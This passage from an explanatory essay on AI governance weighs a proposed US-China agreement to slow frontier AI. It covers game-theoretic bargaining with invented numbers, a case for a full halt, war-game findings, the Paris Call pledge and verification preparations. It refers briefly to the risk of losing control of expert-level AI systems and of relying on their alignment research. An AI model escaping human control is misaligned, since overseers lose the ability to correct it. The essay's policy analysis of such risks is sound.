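Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that solving inspections would still leave the harder problem of power. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

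Two countries endangered by the same race can still both gain from an agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that control of advanced AI is worth 100, and that the United States and China both give the United States a 70% chance of winning a race and the race a 40% chance of destroying everything. Racing is then worth 42 to the United States and 18 to China. An agreement with a 15% chance of catastrophe is worth 85 in total, so both do better under any split that gives the United States between 42 and 67.

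If they think the race is only 10% likely to end in catastrophe, racing is worth 63 to one side and 27 to the other. That totals 90, more than the 85 available, so no split satisfies both. Overconfidence also makes a deal harder. If the danger were back at 40% but Beijing also thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each side would demand 42, leaving only 1 point to bargain over. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest when leaders doubt the danger, as President Trump has done, or overrate their own chances.

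A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the scenario assumes politicians will come to see AI and relations with China as a single issue, which few do now. The reader also thinks a frightened government might take over the AI companies, an option the scenario leaves out. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

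#### The case for a full halt

Some researchers would stop frontier development altogether. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* discusses Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's comparison of strategies. They favour "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments would build the means to stop AI development and then use them. According to the article, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. It doesn't require anyone to control AIs as capable as the best human experts, or to trust their alignment research, as Plan A eventually does.

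A plan with fewer conditions isn't always more likely to work. A plan that needs three independent conditions, each with a 60% chance of being met, has a 22% chance of success, which is higher than that of a plan that needs only one condition with a 10% chance. A halt would probably face stronger opposition than a slowdown, because it gives up more of AI's benefits and threatens more of the industry's value.

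Hidden projects are also more dangerous under a halt, because a secret project with few chips gets closer to the public ones every year. In Plan A the public projects keep advancing, so a secret one falls further behind. However, halting would avoid the risk of losing control of the expert-level AIs. Both plans begin by stopping new training and counting chips, so governments could agree on the first year without deciding whether to restart training.

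#### What players do in war games

Intelligence Rising, the game in which teams run governments and AI companies, offers a little evidence about how people use a leader's powers. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues report that international agreements recurred in the games, as did challenges to their durability. Players also struggled to reconcile companies' interests with those of their countries, and an unexpected crisis could change a game dramatically.

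This fits Plan A's emphasis on inspections. But players give up only an imaginary lead and don't answer to voters or investors, so they may sign agreements more readily than real leaders would.

#### The Paris Call

Real governments have so far promised much less. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

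The alerts could still be useful, since a company that hears quickly about a rival's incident can check its own agents for the same fault. But the pledge isn't meant to slow frontier AI development, and it couldn't, because the two leading AI powers aren't part of it.

#### Preparing before a crisis

A president who suddenly wanted an agreement would also need equipment to verify it, which Astral Codex Ten estimates would take one or two years to develop. Without it, Lifland and colleagues warn, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, which would make the agreement much harder to accept.

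Governments can do some of this work before they reach an agreement. Lifland and colleagues recommend trying out a small requirement for safety research, initially about 5% of compute, and arranging access for auditors in advance. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. An American president could start doing this without waiting for China, and inspectors would have some practice by the time there was a treaty to enforce.
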